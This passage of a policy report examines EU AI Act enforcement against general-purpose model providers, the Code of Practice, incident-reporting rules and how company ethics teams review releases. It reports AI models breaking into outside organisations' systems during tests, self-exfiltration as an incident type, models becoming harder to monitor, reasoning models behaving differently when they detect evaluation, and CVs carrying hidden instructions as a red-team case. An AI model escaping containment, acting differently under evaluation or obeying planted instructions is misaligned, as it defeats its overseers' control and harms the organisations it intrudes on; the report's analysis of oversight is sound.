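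The Code also covers how companies are organised. A company can meet the commitment on responsibilities by having a senior executive monitor systemic risk, provided that executive does not also run research or product development. Signatories must promote a "healthy risk culture", and the Code's examples include giving risk staff enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking. The high-risk rules, by comparison, require an accountability framework but do not require companies to separate the people who check a product from those who profit from its launch.

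### Who sets the acceptable level of risk

The company that develops the model decides how much risk is acceptable. The Act contains no figure, and the Code requires signatories to choose and justify their own criteria. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that no major framework for regulating AI has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms. Aviation regulators, by contrast, expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

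There is a reasonable case for not copying aviation yet. Aviation engineers derive failure probabilities from decades of data on parts that fail in known ways, and no comparable record exists for models that could help someone make a pathogen. No one could show whether a model met a legal limit of one in a million, however strict that limit looked. Capability tiers are easier to test because an evaluator can find out whether a model breaks into a practice network, even if the probability of a real attack remains a guess.

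The objection to letting companies set their own risk criteria is the same as for self-assessment of the ranking tool, but more people are exposed. A company under competitive pressure decides how much risk the public should bear from its product. It can also change its criteria as a model approaches them, provided it records how and why. The AI Office can compare the old and new versions and question the reasons, which limits this somewhat. Even so, officials will find it easier to show that a company broke its own rule than that the rule was too lenient, and a risk that one company calls "moderate" may be "critical" at another. Common definitions of the tiers for the four compulsory risks would help, even without a figure for probability.

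### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Article 55 doesn't define "undue delay", so the Code sets deadlines for a first report. These deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
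| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report must cover the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with an analysis of the causes within 60 days after that. Under the Code, a report is not treated as an admission of wrongdoing.

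Most of these deadlines resemble those for high-risk systems, but the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches is new. The 2024 text of the Act did not name such breaches in its definition of a serious incident. A provider outside the Code could therefore argue that it need not report a breach that causes no other serious harm. The Code also defines near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss can require a company to update its model report, but it does not start the deadlines in the table.

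### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. A year earlier, Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews that the code had about 26 initial signatories. Signatories have also met in a task force under the AI Office since the end of January 2026, according to *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

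Some companies signed the Code with reservations. Google warned in July 2025 that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe, particularly if they departed from EU copyright law or exposed trade secrets. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright chapter an overreach.

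Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He is partly right, since the Act does not mention six-monthly reports or separate risk executives. But these are one way to meet a broad duty in the Act, and a company can propose another. Meta was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026, and neither were the large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek.

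A company that refuses to sign the Code keeps all its legal duties and must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies, as xAI must for transparency and copyright. Signing gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance but does not prove it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

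The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it. The AI Office can compare these companies' conduct with a shared procedure and with each company's own written tiers. Meta uses a different procedure, so the Office must first judge whether that procedure is good enough, which takes its officials more work.

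## Who enforces the Act and what they have done so far

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, will have to judge Meta's procedure. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. Both started enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. By early December the Commission had sent questions to more than thirty companies but had not announced a fine or an order against any model provider.

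### Which authority supervises which product

In the ranking tool example, the AI Office supervises the company that built the language model, and a national authority supervises the software firm and the supermarket chain. If the model company sold its own ranking tool, the AI Office would supervise that tool too. According to the European Commission's announcement of the start of enforcement, the AI Office covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms. Grok fits both descriptions, so the AI Office would handle a breach of the new ban on sexualised images.

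| Product | Main enforcer |
|---|---|
| Language model that other firms rent | AI Office |
| Chatbot sold by the developer of its model | AI Office |
| Ranking tool built on a rented model | National market surveillance authority |
| AI that an EU institution uses | European Data Protection Supervisor |

Putting one body in charge of models has a practical advantage over the GDPR's approach, which splits the work among 27 countries' data protection authorities and has slowed enforcement (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

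Article 79 sets out the procedure for the ranking tool. If a national authority has good reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates the system. If it finds a breach, it gives the firm at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the firm does nothing, the authority can ban the system from its own market and must inform the Commission and the other member states. The ban counts as justified if none of them objects within three months, and the other member states must then restrict the system too.

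A Scientific Panel advises both levels. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Most are academics. The panel can't give companies orders, but it can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model that may pose a systemic risk, which gives the Office grounds to evaluate the model. The European Commission's list of members includes Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. They know the rules well, but they may not be the best people to judge whether those rules are too weak.

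### The steps against a model provider

If the AI Office suspects that a company released a model without properly testing whether it could attack computer networks, the Office can start by asking the company informally. Before August 2026 it could do nothing more, so what it learned depended on what the company chose to share. In May, KFGO, a US radio station, carried a report that OpenAI had offered the Commission access, but that talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage.

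The Office's first formal step is to request documents or information under Article 91. It can ask for the model's technical documentation, the company's risk assessment and the test results that support it. The Office must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline.

If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. It may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. In the example, the evaluators could run the network tests that the company skipped.

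Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures, and the Commission can fine a company that doesn't carry them out. It can tell the company to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Before requesting measures, it may open a "structured dialogue" in which the company offers commitments. The Commission can make these commitments binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. This could fix a problem years before a court would. However, Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, companies will conclude that the AI Office does not want a confrontation.

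As a last step, the Commission can fine a provider under *Article 101* of the Act. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion by Christoph's estimate. The same maximum applies to breaking the rules, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model and ignoring a requested measure, so hiding evidence does not lower a company's maximum fine. The Commission must show intent or negligence and let the company respond to its preliminary findings. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

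The Commission does not have to go through every step. For example, if a company had never published its training summary, the Commission would have no reason to evaluate the model first.

### Fines for AI systems

Article 99 covers fines for AI systems, and national authorities or courts impose most of them. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* sets out three tiers of fines. The last column here shows the turnover above which the percentage-based fine exceeds the fixed amount.

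| Breach | Maximum fine, whichever is higher | Percentage is higher above |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | €500 million |
| Other duties of providers and deployers | €15 million or 3% | €500 million |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €750 million |

For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two amounts is the maximum, as the compliance vendor Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* notes. Suppose that in 2028 an authority finds that the ranking tool's provider never examined its training data for bias. This breach belongs to the middle tier. If the provider is a small firm with a turnover of €20 million, the calculation is:

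3% × €20 million = €0.6 million, which is less than €15 million, so the maximum is €600,000.

A large provider with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, because 3% of its turnover is more than €15 million. A firm with a turnover of €100 million that is too big for the small-firm rule could in theory be fined €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. These are maximums, and authorities have to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

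Article 101 does not lower the maximum fine for small firms. A start-up that develops a general-purpose model can therefore be fined up to €15 million no matter how little it earns, although the fine must be proportionate.

### What the AI Office did in 2026

The first test of these powers came from incidents just before they took effect. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a test. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. EU officials quoted by Euronext said both companies had told the Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly. The officials were considering whether to follow up formally.

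The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, whose firm acts as the EU representative of model providers, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The news came out two days later, when Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received a request.

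Accounts differ on what the requests were about. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described two strands, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. The consultancy Nemko Digital links the figure of more than 30 companies to the copyright requests alone. Both versions fit Mätzler's account, in which the Office asked general-purpose model providers about their duties and asked those whose models pose systemic risk additional questions about evaluation, risk and incidents.

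It is less clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received requests in August. Regnier said the requests had gone mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office, and both companies were already in such contact.

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face incident. On 11 September, independent researchers published an account of an earlier incident, saying that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the May incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' more serious allegations.

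Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, which involved a German-language website. Cornelißen, citing Reuters, writes that the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both could be right if OpenAI reported it late or sent something that officials did not regard as a proper report. Regnier declined to say when the report had arrived and said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box".

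On 11 September he also told reporters that providers should get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict or recall models, the most severe measure in the Act. No recall followed. By then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. Anthropic had offered the agency access to its earlier Mythos model, so this testing does not show that the Commission has used its power to demand access.

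The Commission has sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed them in Dublin on 14 October. The requests predate her disclosure by at least a few days, because the news agency dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. Virkkunen also spoke to the Scientific Panel that day, at a special meeting about models escaping their developers' control.

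The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on security, the Office asked whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office had found the documents insufficient.

The Commission asked the two companies for more information in November. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

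On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to The Next Web's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Euronews had written in October that the EU was "investigating" the companies, which was true only in the everyday sense, because the Commission had opened no formal proceedings.

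Four months without a fine is not slow by the Commission's standards. The Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X that December and fined it two years later. But a new AI model can be obsolete within a year, so a decision that takes two years will probably concern a model that few people still use. Requests and binding commitments may therefore matter more than fines in the AI Office's work.

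### Does the Act reach a model that is still under test?

Any case against OpenAI or Anthropic may depend on Article 2(8), which excludes from the Act research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they go on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the incidents as the first test of the limits of this exclusion.

Lawyers who think the Act doesn't apply can point to the exclusion itself and to the definition of a general-purpose AI model, which leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On this reading, an unreleased model is not yet a general-purpose AI model in law, so its developer has no duty under Article 55 to assess its risks or report incidents. The companies could add that legislators created the exclusion because a lab must be able to study dangerous behaviour before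 it knows how to prevent it.

The opposing reading relies on the last sentence of Article 2(8), under which the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. A model that enters another organisation's systems is operating in the real world, but nobody intended these models to end up there.

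A better argument for applying the Act is that some of its duties begin before release. A company may have to notify the Commission of a model while still training it, and according to the Act's preamble, providers should manage systemic risk throughout the model's lifecycle. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This reading fits the purpose of the rules, since a model able to break into a company's network can do so before it goes on sale.

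The companies have the stronger case on the wording if the model has never been released, because a preamble can help a court interpret an article but can't override it. The exclusion helps them much less if the model was already on sale, because a further test of a released model does not take place "prior to" its release. The Commission therefore needs to establish which model each company was testing and whether it was available in the EU at the time. It could also avoid the dispute by examining a later, released model and asking whether the company's safety framework took account of what had gone wrong.

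The companies also have a defence based on timing. Model providers' duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to fine them only since 2 August 2026, after the May and July incidents. EU law does not allow retroactive penalties. The Commission would have an easier case if a breach continued past 2 August, for instance if a company still had not reported an incident or fixed the weakness behind it.

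Under the narrow reading, other laws would still apply. Article 2(8) requires tests to comply with the rest of EU law, and breaking into computers is a crime in every member state. But criminal law deals with an intrusion after it happens and usually requires intent, whereas Article 55 would require the developer to take precautions.

### What counts as a serious incident?

The duty to report serious incidents depends on a definition that was not written for intrusions. The definition covers direct or indirect harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of its terms are undefined or vague.

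Suppose a model enters a company's servers during a test and reads some files, and the company spends a week securing its network. Under a narrow reading of "serious incident", this would not count. Nobody was hurt, the servers still work, and a week's wages for security staff are a financial loss rather than serious harm to property. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may be using a fairly narrow interpretation, because it reported what seems to be its worst known incident but left out at least one other.

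On a broad reading, the same intrusion is reportable if the files contained personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU and the breach of that right need only be an indirect result. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, also supports this reading by setting a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The Code cannot widen the legal definition, but a company that ignores the deadline can hardly rely on the Code as proof that it meets its duty to report.

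*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Herbosch is a member of the Scientific Panel, so the doubt is not limited to the companies' lawyers.

A reporting rule that depends on the damage done treats the same failure of containment differently according to luck, such as whether a model that escapes from a test reads a payroll file or an empty folder. The AI Office would learn more if companies had to report every unauthorised entry into an outside system, even a harmless one. Companies would object that officials would receive too many trivial reports, but a short form for minor cases would largely solve that problem. The Commission could base the form on its published template for serious incidents, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI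 Act* describes.

### How many people do the work

In June 2026 Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe. The total includes staff in units for robotics and AI in health, so not all of them enforce the Act. The AI safety figure leaves out the regulation and compliance unit, which also works on the Act. The figures don't show how many staff can test a model themselves.

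The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times as many as the safety unit has, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same jobs. The Office also has more to do now, because the AI Omnibus made it responsible for the chatbots and other systems that model developers themselves sell, and because it has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for firms that build on other companies' models.

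The Office can get help from ENISA, the Scientific Panel and a lead scientific adviser it has appointed to support testing. But the panel's members have other jobs, and Christoph says the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models is even smaller than the Office's own staff. In November Pour Demain and other organisations urged EU leaders to fund more capacity to check what companies declare, such as how much compute they used and how their models performed in tests. This seems the right priority, because more than 30 companies can send the Office thousands of pages, and if its staff cannot rerun any of the tests, they can check only whether those pages are consistent with one another.

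The national authorities are further behind. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name them, but some missed the deadline, and these delays contributed to the postponement of the high-risk rules. The European Parliament and Council did not specify how many countries were late. Some authorities are active. In November, member states shared their experience with market surveillance and the bans at a meeting of the AI Board, where national representatives coordinate their work.

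A delay in setting up a national authority does less damage in 2026 than it would have under the original timetable, because these authorities now enforce mainly the bans and the transparency rules. From December 2027 they will also have to check hiring tools, exam marking and credit scores, most of which no outside body will have examined before sale. The Act requires them to have staff who understand AI, data protection and fundamental rights, and software companies want to hire the same people. The ranking tool's CE mark will be valid in all 27 countries, so a weak authority in its provider's home country will also leave applicants elsewhere less protected, unless an authority in one of those countries inspects the tool.

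## How ethics teams are organised and how a release review works

Because most hiring tools get no outside check, the last people to look for harm before launch will usually work for the company that made the tool. What they can do about a problem depends on whom they report to and what the company's rules let them decide.

### Six ways to organise the work

A central office writes the company's AI rules and reviews the riskiest products. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes one such office, the Office of Responsible AI. A Responsible AI Council of corporate vice presidents meets quarterly to oversee the wider programme. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council. Responsible AI leaders also brief a committee of the board.

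Other specialists work inside product teams. Microsoft calls them champions, and IBM calls them focal points. They know the product and hear about plans early, but they may depend on the same managers who want to launch it.

IBM also has a cross-department review board. The company says it set up the board in 2019 as the AI Ethics Board and has since renamed it the Responsible Technology Board. Members introduced in IBM (2024) include senior staff from privacy, research, public policy and product management. A committee of IBM's most senior leaders oversees the board and, according to IBM, helps set how much risk the company will accept.

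An internal research group studies the methods reviewers use. At Microsoft, the Sociotechnical Alignment Center examines whether AI tests measure what they are supposed to measure. Such a group rarely decides whether a product launches, but its findings can change the tests the product must pass.

An outside advisory council brings in people whose careers don't depend on the company. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier set out five choices a company makes when designing an ethics board: what the board is responsible for, what legal structure it has, who sits on it, what resources it gets, and how it makes decisions, including whether those decisions bind the company. Most outside councils only advise, and the company can easily dissolve them. Google dissolved one in April 2019, less than two weeks after announcing it.

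Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, have safety groups that test for severe harms such as help with biological weapons. These groups usually report to the lab's leadership.

| Form | Usually reports to | Whose budget | Usual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central office | Senior executives | Head office | Writes rules and sets conditions |
| Specialists in product teams | Product managers | Product group | Advise |
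| Cross-department board | Top executives | Members' departments | Sets conditions, sometimes blocks |
| Research group | Head of research | Research division | Advises |
| Outside council | Chief executive or directors | Head office | Advises |
| Frontier safety group | Lab leadership | The lab | Recommends, sometimes blocks |

The company always pays its ethics staff, but it matters which budget the money comes from. A product manager who pays for a specialist can move that person to other work after an unwelcome finding, whereas a central office is harder for one product group to punish.

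### Intake and sorting by risk

Suppose the software firm that makes the applicant-ranking tool had adopted Microsoft's procedure. At intake, the product team would describe what the tool does, who will use it and which model it runs on. At Microsoft, employees answer a few factual questions, and software uses the answers to select the product's requirements. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) puts the 2024 figure at just over 1,300.

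The team must also report the product as a "sensitive use" if its foreseeable use or misuse meets any of three criteria:

- It could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury.
- It could restrict people's human rights.

The ranking tool meets the first criterion because it affects who gets a job. The AI Act classifies a product by the purpose its provider intends, but Microsoft's test also counts uses that the company can foresee but doesn't intend.

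Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, including more than 450, or about a quarter, in the year to June 2026. Over 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% involved products Microsoft was building for a particular customer.

The easiest way for a product team to evade the review is to describe its product misleadingly at intake. If the team calls its ranking tool a "CV organiser", the software may select the wrong requirements. Microsoft has added quality checks on intake answers, but reviewers still depend heavily on what the product team tells them.

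A team can also start building before anyone reviews the idea. Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) cite research in *Making the Right Thing* showing that ethical problems are often infeasible to fix once a model is trained. They designed a session in which a team compares 10 to 20 product ideas within two hours on ethical risks, cost, feasibility and demand. The professionals who tried it were open to discussing ethics at that stage. In such a session, the software firm might decide to build a tool that tells applicants what is missing from their applications, which would help recruiters without ranking anyone.

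### Impact assessment and testing

In the impact assessment, the product team records who could be harmed and how. IBM's version covers what data the developers used, who will use the product and where, and whether people could use it for a harmful second purpose. For instance, a supermarket chain might use the ranking tool to choose which staff to dismiss. IBM also keeps a list of more than 60 AI risks and uses a questionnaire to identify those relevant to a product.

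The product team usually writes the first draft of the assessment. A reviewer can challenge it, but the team can fill it with general statements that would fit any product. A reviewer can test a specific statement such as "The tool may mark down applicants with career gaps", but not one as vague as "The tool may contain bias".

The next step is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a product fail or cause harm. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which is independent of the product teams, tests products designated as high-risk, while product teams generally test the others themselves, according to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. Product teams therefore probably did this testing themselves for most of the nearly 2,500 products and features reviewed in the following year.

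Microsoft also runs automated tests. One AI model simulates a hostile user talking to the product, and a second model grades the product's answers. People then grade a sample so that the testers can correct the second model's instructions. This lets a company run far more tests than human testers could, but the grades can be wrong. Microsoft's Sociotechnical Alignment Center found that common ways of using one AI to judge another can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. Other Microsoft researchers found that models built for reasoning behave differently when they detect an evaluation.

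A product team can weaken this step by choosing easy tests or by changing the product afterwards. If the software firm replaces the language model in its ranking tool a week before launch, the test results describe the earlier version. Microsoft saw more teams bring such model upgrades to review in 2024. The procedure depends on teams doing this, because a reviewer cannot otherwise know that the model has changed.

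### Fixes and sign-off

Reviewers and the product team then agree on what must change. At Microsoft, a sensitive-use review ends in requirements that often go beyond the company's general rules.

Smart Impression, a Microsoft feature that drafts the summary of a radiology report, had to meet such requirements. The main risk was that a draft would not match the radiologist's findings. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team left the feature off by default and blocked the filing of any draft that a radiologist had not reviewed and approved. The team also added a way to report errors and documented the feature's limitations. More than 100 radiologists then tried it on 40,000 reports before a wider release.

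By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three-quarters with minor edits or none. These acceptance rates show that radiologists found the drafts useful, but they are weak evidence of accuracy, because the mammography experiment showed that people also accept wrong suggestions from AI. The team's separate checks for mismatches between drafts and findings are better evidence of accuracy.

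Some fixes are much simpler. When Microsoft tested its Phi-4 model on voice recordings, the model inferred sensitive characteristics, such as personality or region of origin, in 27% of the test prompts. The rate fell to 0.4% when the model was told not to do this. The ranking tool could be harder to fix. If the tool marks down career gaps because past managers did, the firm may need different training data, and the reviewer may have to insist on a delay.

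At sign-off, reviewers need the test results, proof that the fixes work and a list of the remaining risks. Microsoft's assessment teams look at test results and fixes at each release checkpoint. The usual danger is that a team promises to fix something after launch. A phased release reduces that danger if someone can stop the next phase. Microsoft released Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, to a limited group in March 2026 and made it generally available in June. A phased release gives less protection if the later dates are already set and nobody has to justify expanding access.

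### Disputes and monitoring

Suppose the reviewer wants the ranking tool to ignore career gaps, but the product manager refuses because customers like having gaps considered. At IBM, a focal point can send the case to the ethics board, which the senior leaders' committee oversees. At Microsoft, the executives above the Office of Responsible AI sit on the council, whose members represent engineering, sales and other parts of the business.

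These executives have the authority to settle a dispute and can weigh the harm against the cost of delay, but they are also responsible for the company's revenue. A product manager may go to one of them privately before the reviewer does, or the reviewer may drop the matter to stay on good terms with the product team. The second is realistic, since *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) found that ethics staff lack authority over products and rely on informal relationships. Microsoft employees can also report concerns anonymously.

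After launch, the company collects logs, complaints and reports of misuse. Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025 and escalated more than 600 to full AI safety or security cases. Incident specialists coordinate the response using written procedures for 13 kinds of incident, and the company uses the lessons to update its policies and tests.

Every event that Microsoft classed as an AI incident in 2024 involved deliberate misuse of a product or an attempt to defeat its security, rather than a malfunction or ordinary use. This doesn't show that its products treated everyone fairly. Security staff know how to find traces of an attack, but discrimination can go unnoticed unless someone compares results across groups.

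### Which decision each tool informs

Ethics staff use several standard tools, each suited to a different decision.

| Tool | A question it can answer about the ranking tool | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist or questionnaire | Does it affect who gets a job? | Which review the product needs |
| Model card | Has the developer tested the language model in German? | Whether to build on that model |
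| Fairness toolkit | Do women pass less often than men? | Whether to change the data or the scoring |
| Red-teaming | Can hidden text in a CV push it to the top? | Which safeguards to add before launch |

A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. Microsoft now also publishes cards for finished applications and for the platforms customers use to build their own. Customers with a card do not have to repeat every test, but the card helps only if the tests resemble how they will use the product.

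Fairness toolkits, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, are software packages that calculate differences between groups. As Ahlawat and colleagues note, earlier research found that engineers sometimes adapt a system to suit a toolkit's metrics even when those metrics don't apply. An engineer could make this mistake with the ranking tool. If the toolkit requires a pass or fail result for each applicant, the engineer might count the top 100 as passes and find no difference between men and women. But if recruiters read only the first 20 CVs and most of those belong to men, women are still at a disadvantage.

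Red-teaming would probably miss that problem too, because each ranking might look reasonable on its own. It is better at finding failures that a single example can prove, such as a CV whose hidden instructions change its ranking. A firm that uses only one of these methods can miss a serious harm even if it uses that method well.

### Deciding whether to release a frontier model

Microsoft also develops its own large models, and in May 2024 it joined fifteen other AI labs in making safety commitments about the most advanced models. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out how the company decides whether to release such a model.

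Staff first test the model's general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. They do this during and after initial training, after later training, and before release. Strong results trigger a closer assessment of specific dangers. Testers try to bring out the model's full ability, for instance by giving it tools or training it further on the dangerous task.

They then rate each danger as low, medium, high or critical. For biological and similar weapons, a model is a high risk if it meaningfully helps someone with a general science education to develop and deliver a known weapon. If the rating is high or critical, staff must add safeguards and assess the model again. Microsoft has promised to pause development and deployment if staff cannot bring the risk down to medium.

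Finally, staff send a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance. In it, they must argue that the risk is now low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can release the model securely. The officers or their delegates make the final decision. Internal Microsoft experts who are independent of the development team choose which outside experts take part in the tests.

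When Microsoft updated the framework in February 2026, it added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the list of dangers but set no risk levels for either, because it was still researching how to test for them. Both are among the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to consider.

The framework also lets staff who are assessing a danger consider how much the model adds to what is already available, including models that anyone can download. Supporters argue that withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is free. Critics can reply that every company can use its competitors' releases to justify its own, so the accepted level of danger rises without anyone having chosen it. The supporters are right about a single release, but the critics have identified a real problem when several companies follow the same rule. A fixed upper limit on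 danger, regardless of what competitors release, would address it.

### How the written powers compare

According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while central experts and several other forums review the applications that use the models. A separate council of senior managers and Alphabet directors considers the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, but it only makes recommendations.

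| Procedure | Who reviews or decides | Written power |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, sensitive uses | Office of Responsible AI | Sets requirements |
| Microsoft, frontier models | Executive officers or their delegates | Approve or refuse release |
| Google DeepMind, models | Launch Review forum | Approves release |
| Google, applications | Central experts and launch forums | Review before launch |
| IBM, AI uses | Focal points, then the ethics board | Set conditions; the board also has decision-making powers |

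The clearest powers to stop a release apply to frontier models. For ordinary products, the companies describe reviews and conditions in detail but are less clear about who has the final say if a product team refuses a condition. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI also has a stronger power, which is to define "restricted uses". Microsoft cannot deploy another company's AI application for a restricted use. This kind of rule protects reviewers because they can point to a decision the company made before the product had a launch date.

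A written power is also weak evidence of how often a company uses it. Microsoft's account of its reviews gives the number of cases but not the number of refusals. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports the company's claim that it has declined to build and deploy some AI applications. The numbers of products that reviewers stopped, delayed or substantially changed would be more informative than the total number of cases. A low refusal rate could mean that the reviews are weak, or that product teams drop bad ideas early or fix them during the review.

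### Fairness work and catastrophic-risk work

Fairness staff and catastrophic-risk staff look for different kinds of evidence. A fairness specialist needs many job applications and knowledge of the job to find out whether the ranking tool discriminates. A catastrophic-risk specialist may need only one successful attempt to show that a model can break into a protected network.

Microsoft's framework reflects this division by reserving the frontier procedure for threats to national security and large-scale public safety and leaving other risks to the company's wider AI programme. Documentation for a frontier model can list bias as a remaining risk that the firms building on the model will probably need to test and reduce themselves. This makes sense because those firms know how people will use the model, but it can leave a small software firm with a bias it did not cause and can do little to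 remove.

The two kinds of work overlap most in products that talk to people or act for them. Microsoft's safety framework covers large-scale manipulation, while its ordinary product rules aim to prevent users from becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Both require staff to study how a model influences people in conversation. Reviewers of Copilot Cowork worried about attackers hijacking the agent, which is a security problem. The product also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance or profile people by protected characteristics.

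Safeguards can also create work for both groups. While testing an image generator, Microsoft made its child-safety filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block more harmless pictures. That was reasonable given the harm at stake, but a fairness specialist would still want to check whether the filter wrongly blocks some groups' pictures more often than others', which the safety test alone would not show.

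## What interviews and surveys show about the teams' influence

Companies publish little about the changes their reviewers ask for and don't get, so most of what outsiders know about ethics teams' influence comes from researchers' interviews with staff. These staff say their work has become better organised since about 2023, but they still seldom describe forcing a change that a product team does not want.

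### Half a decade of research

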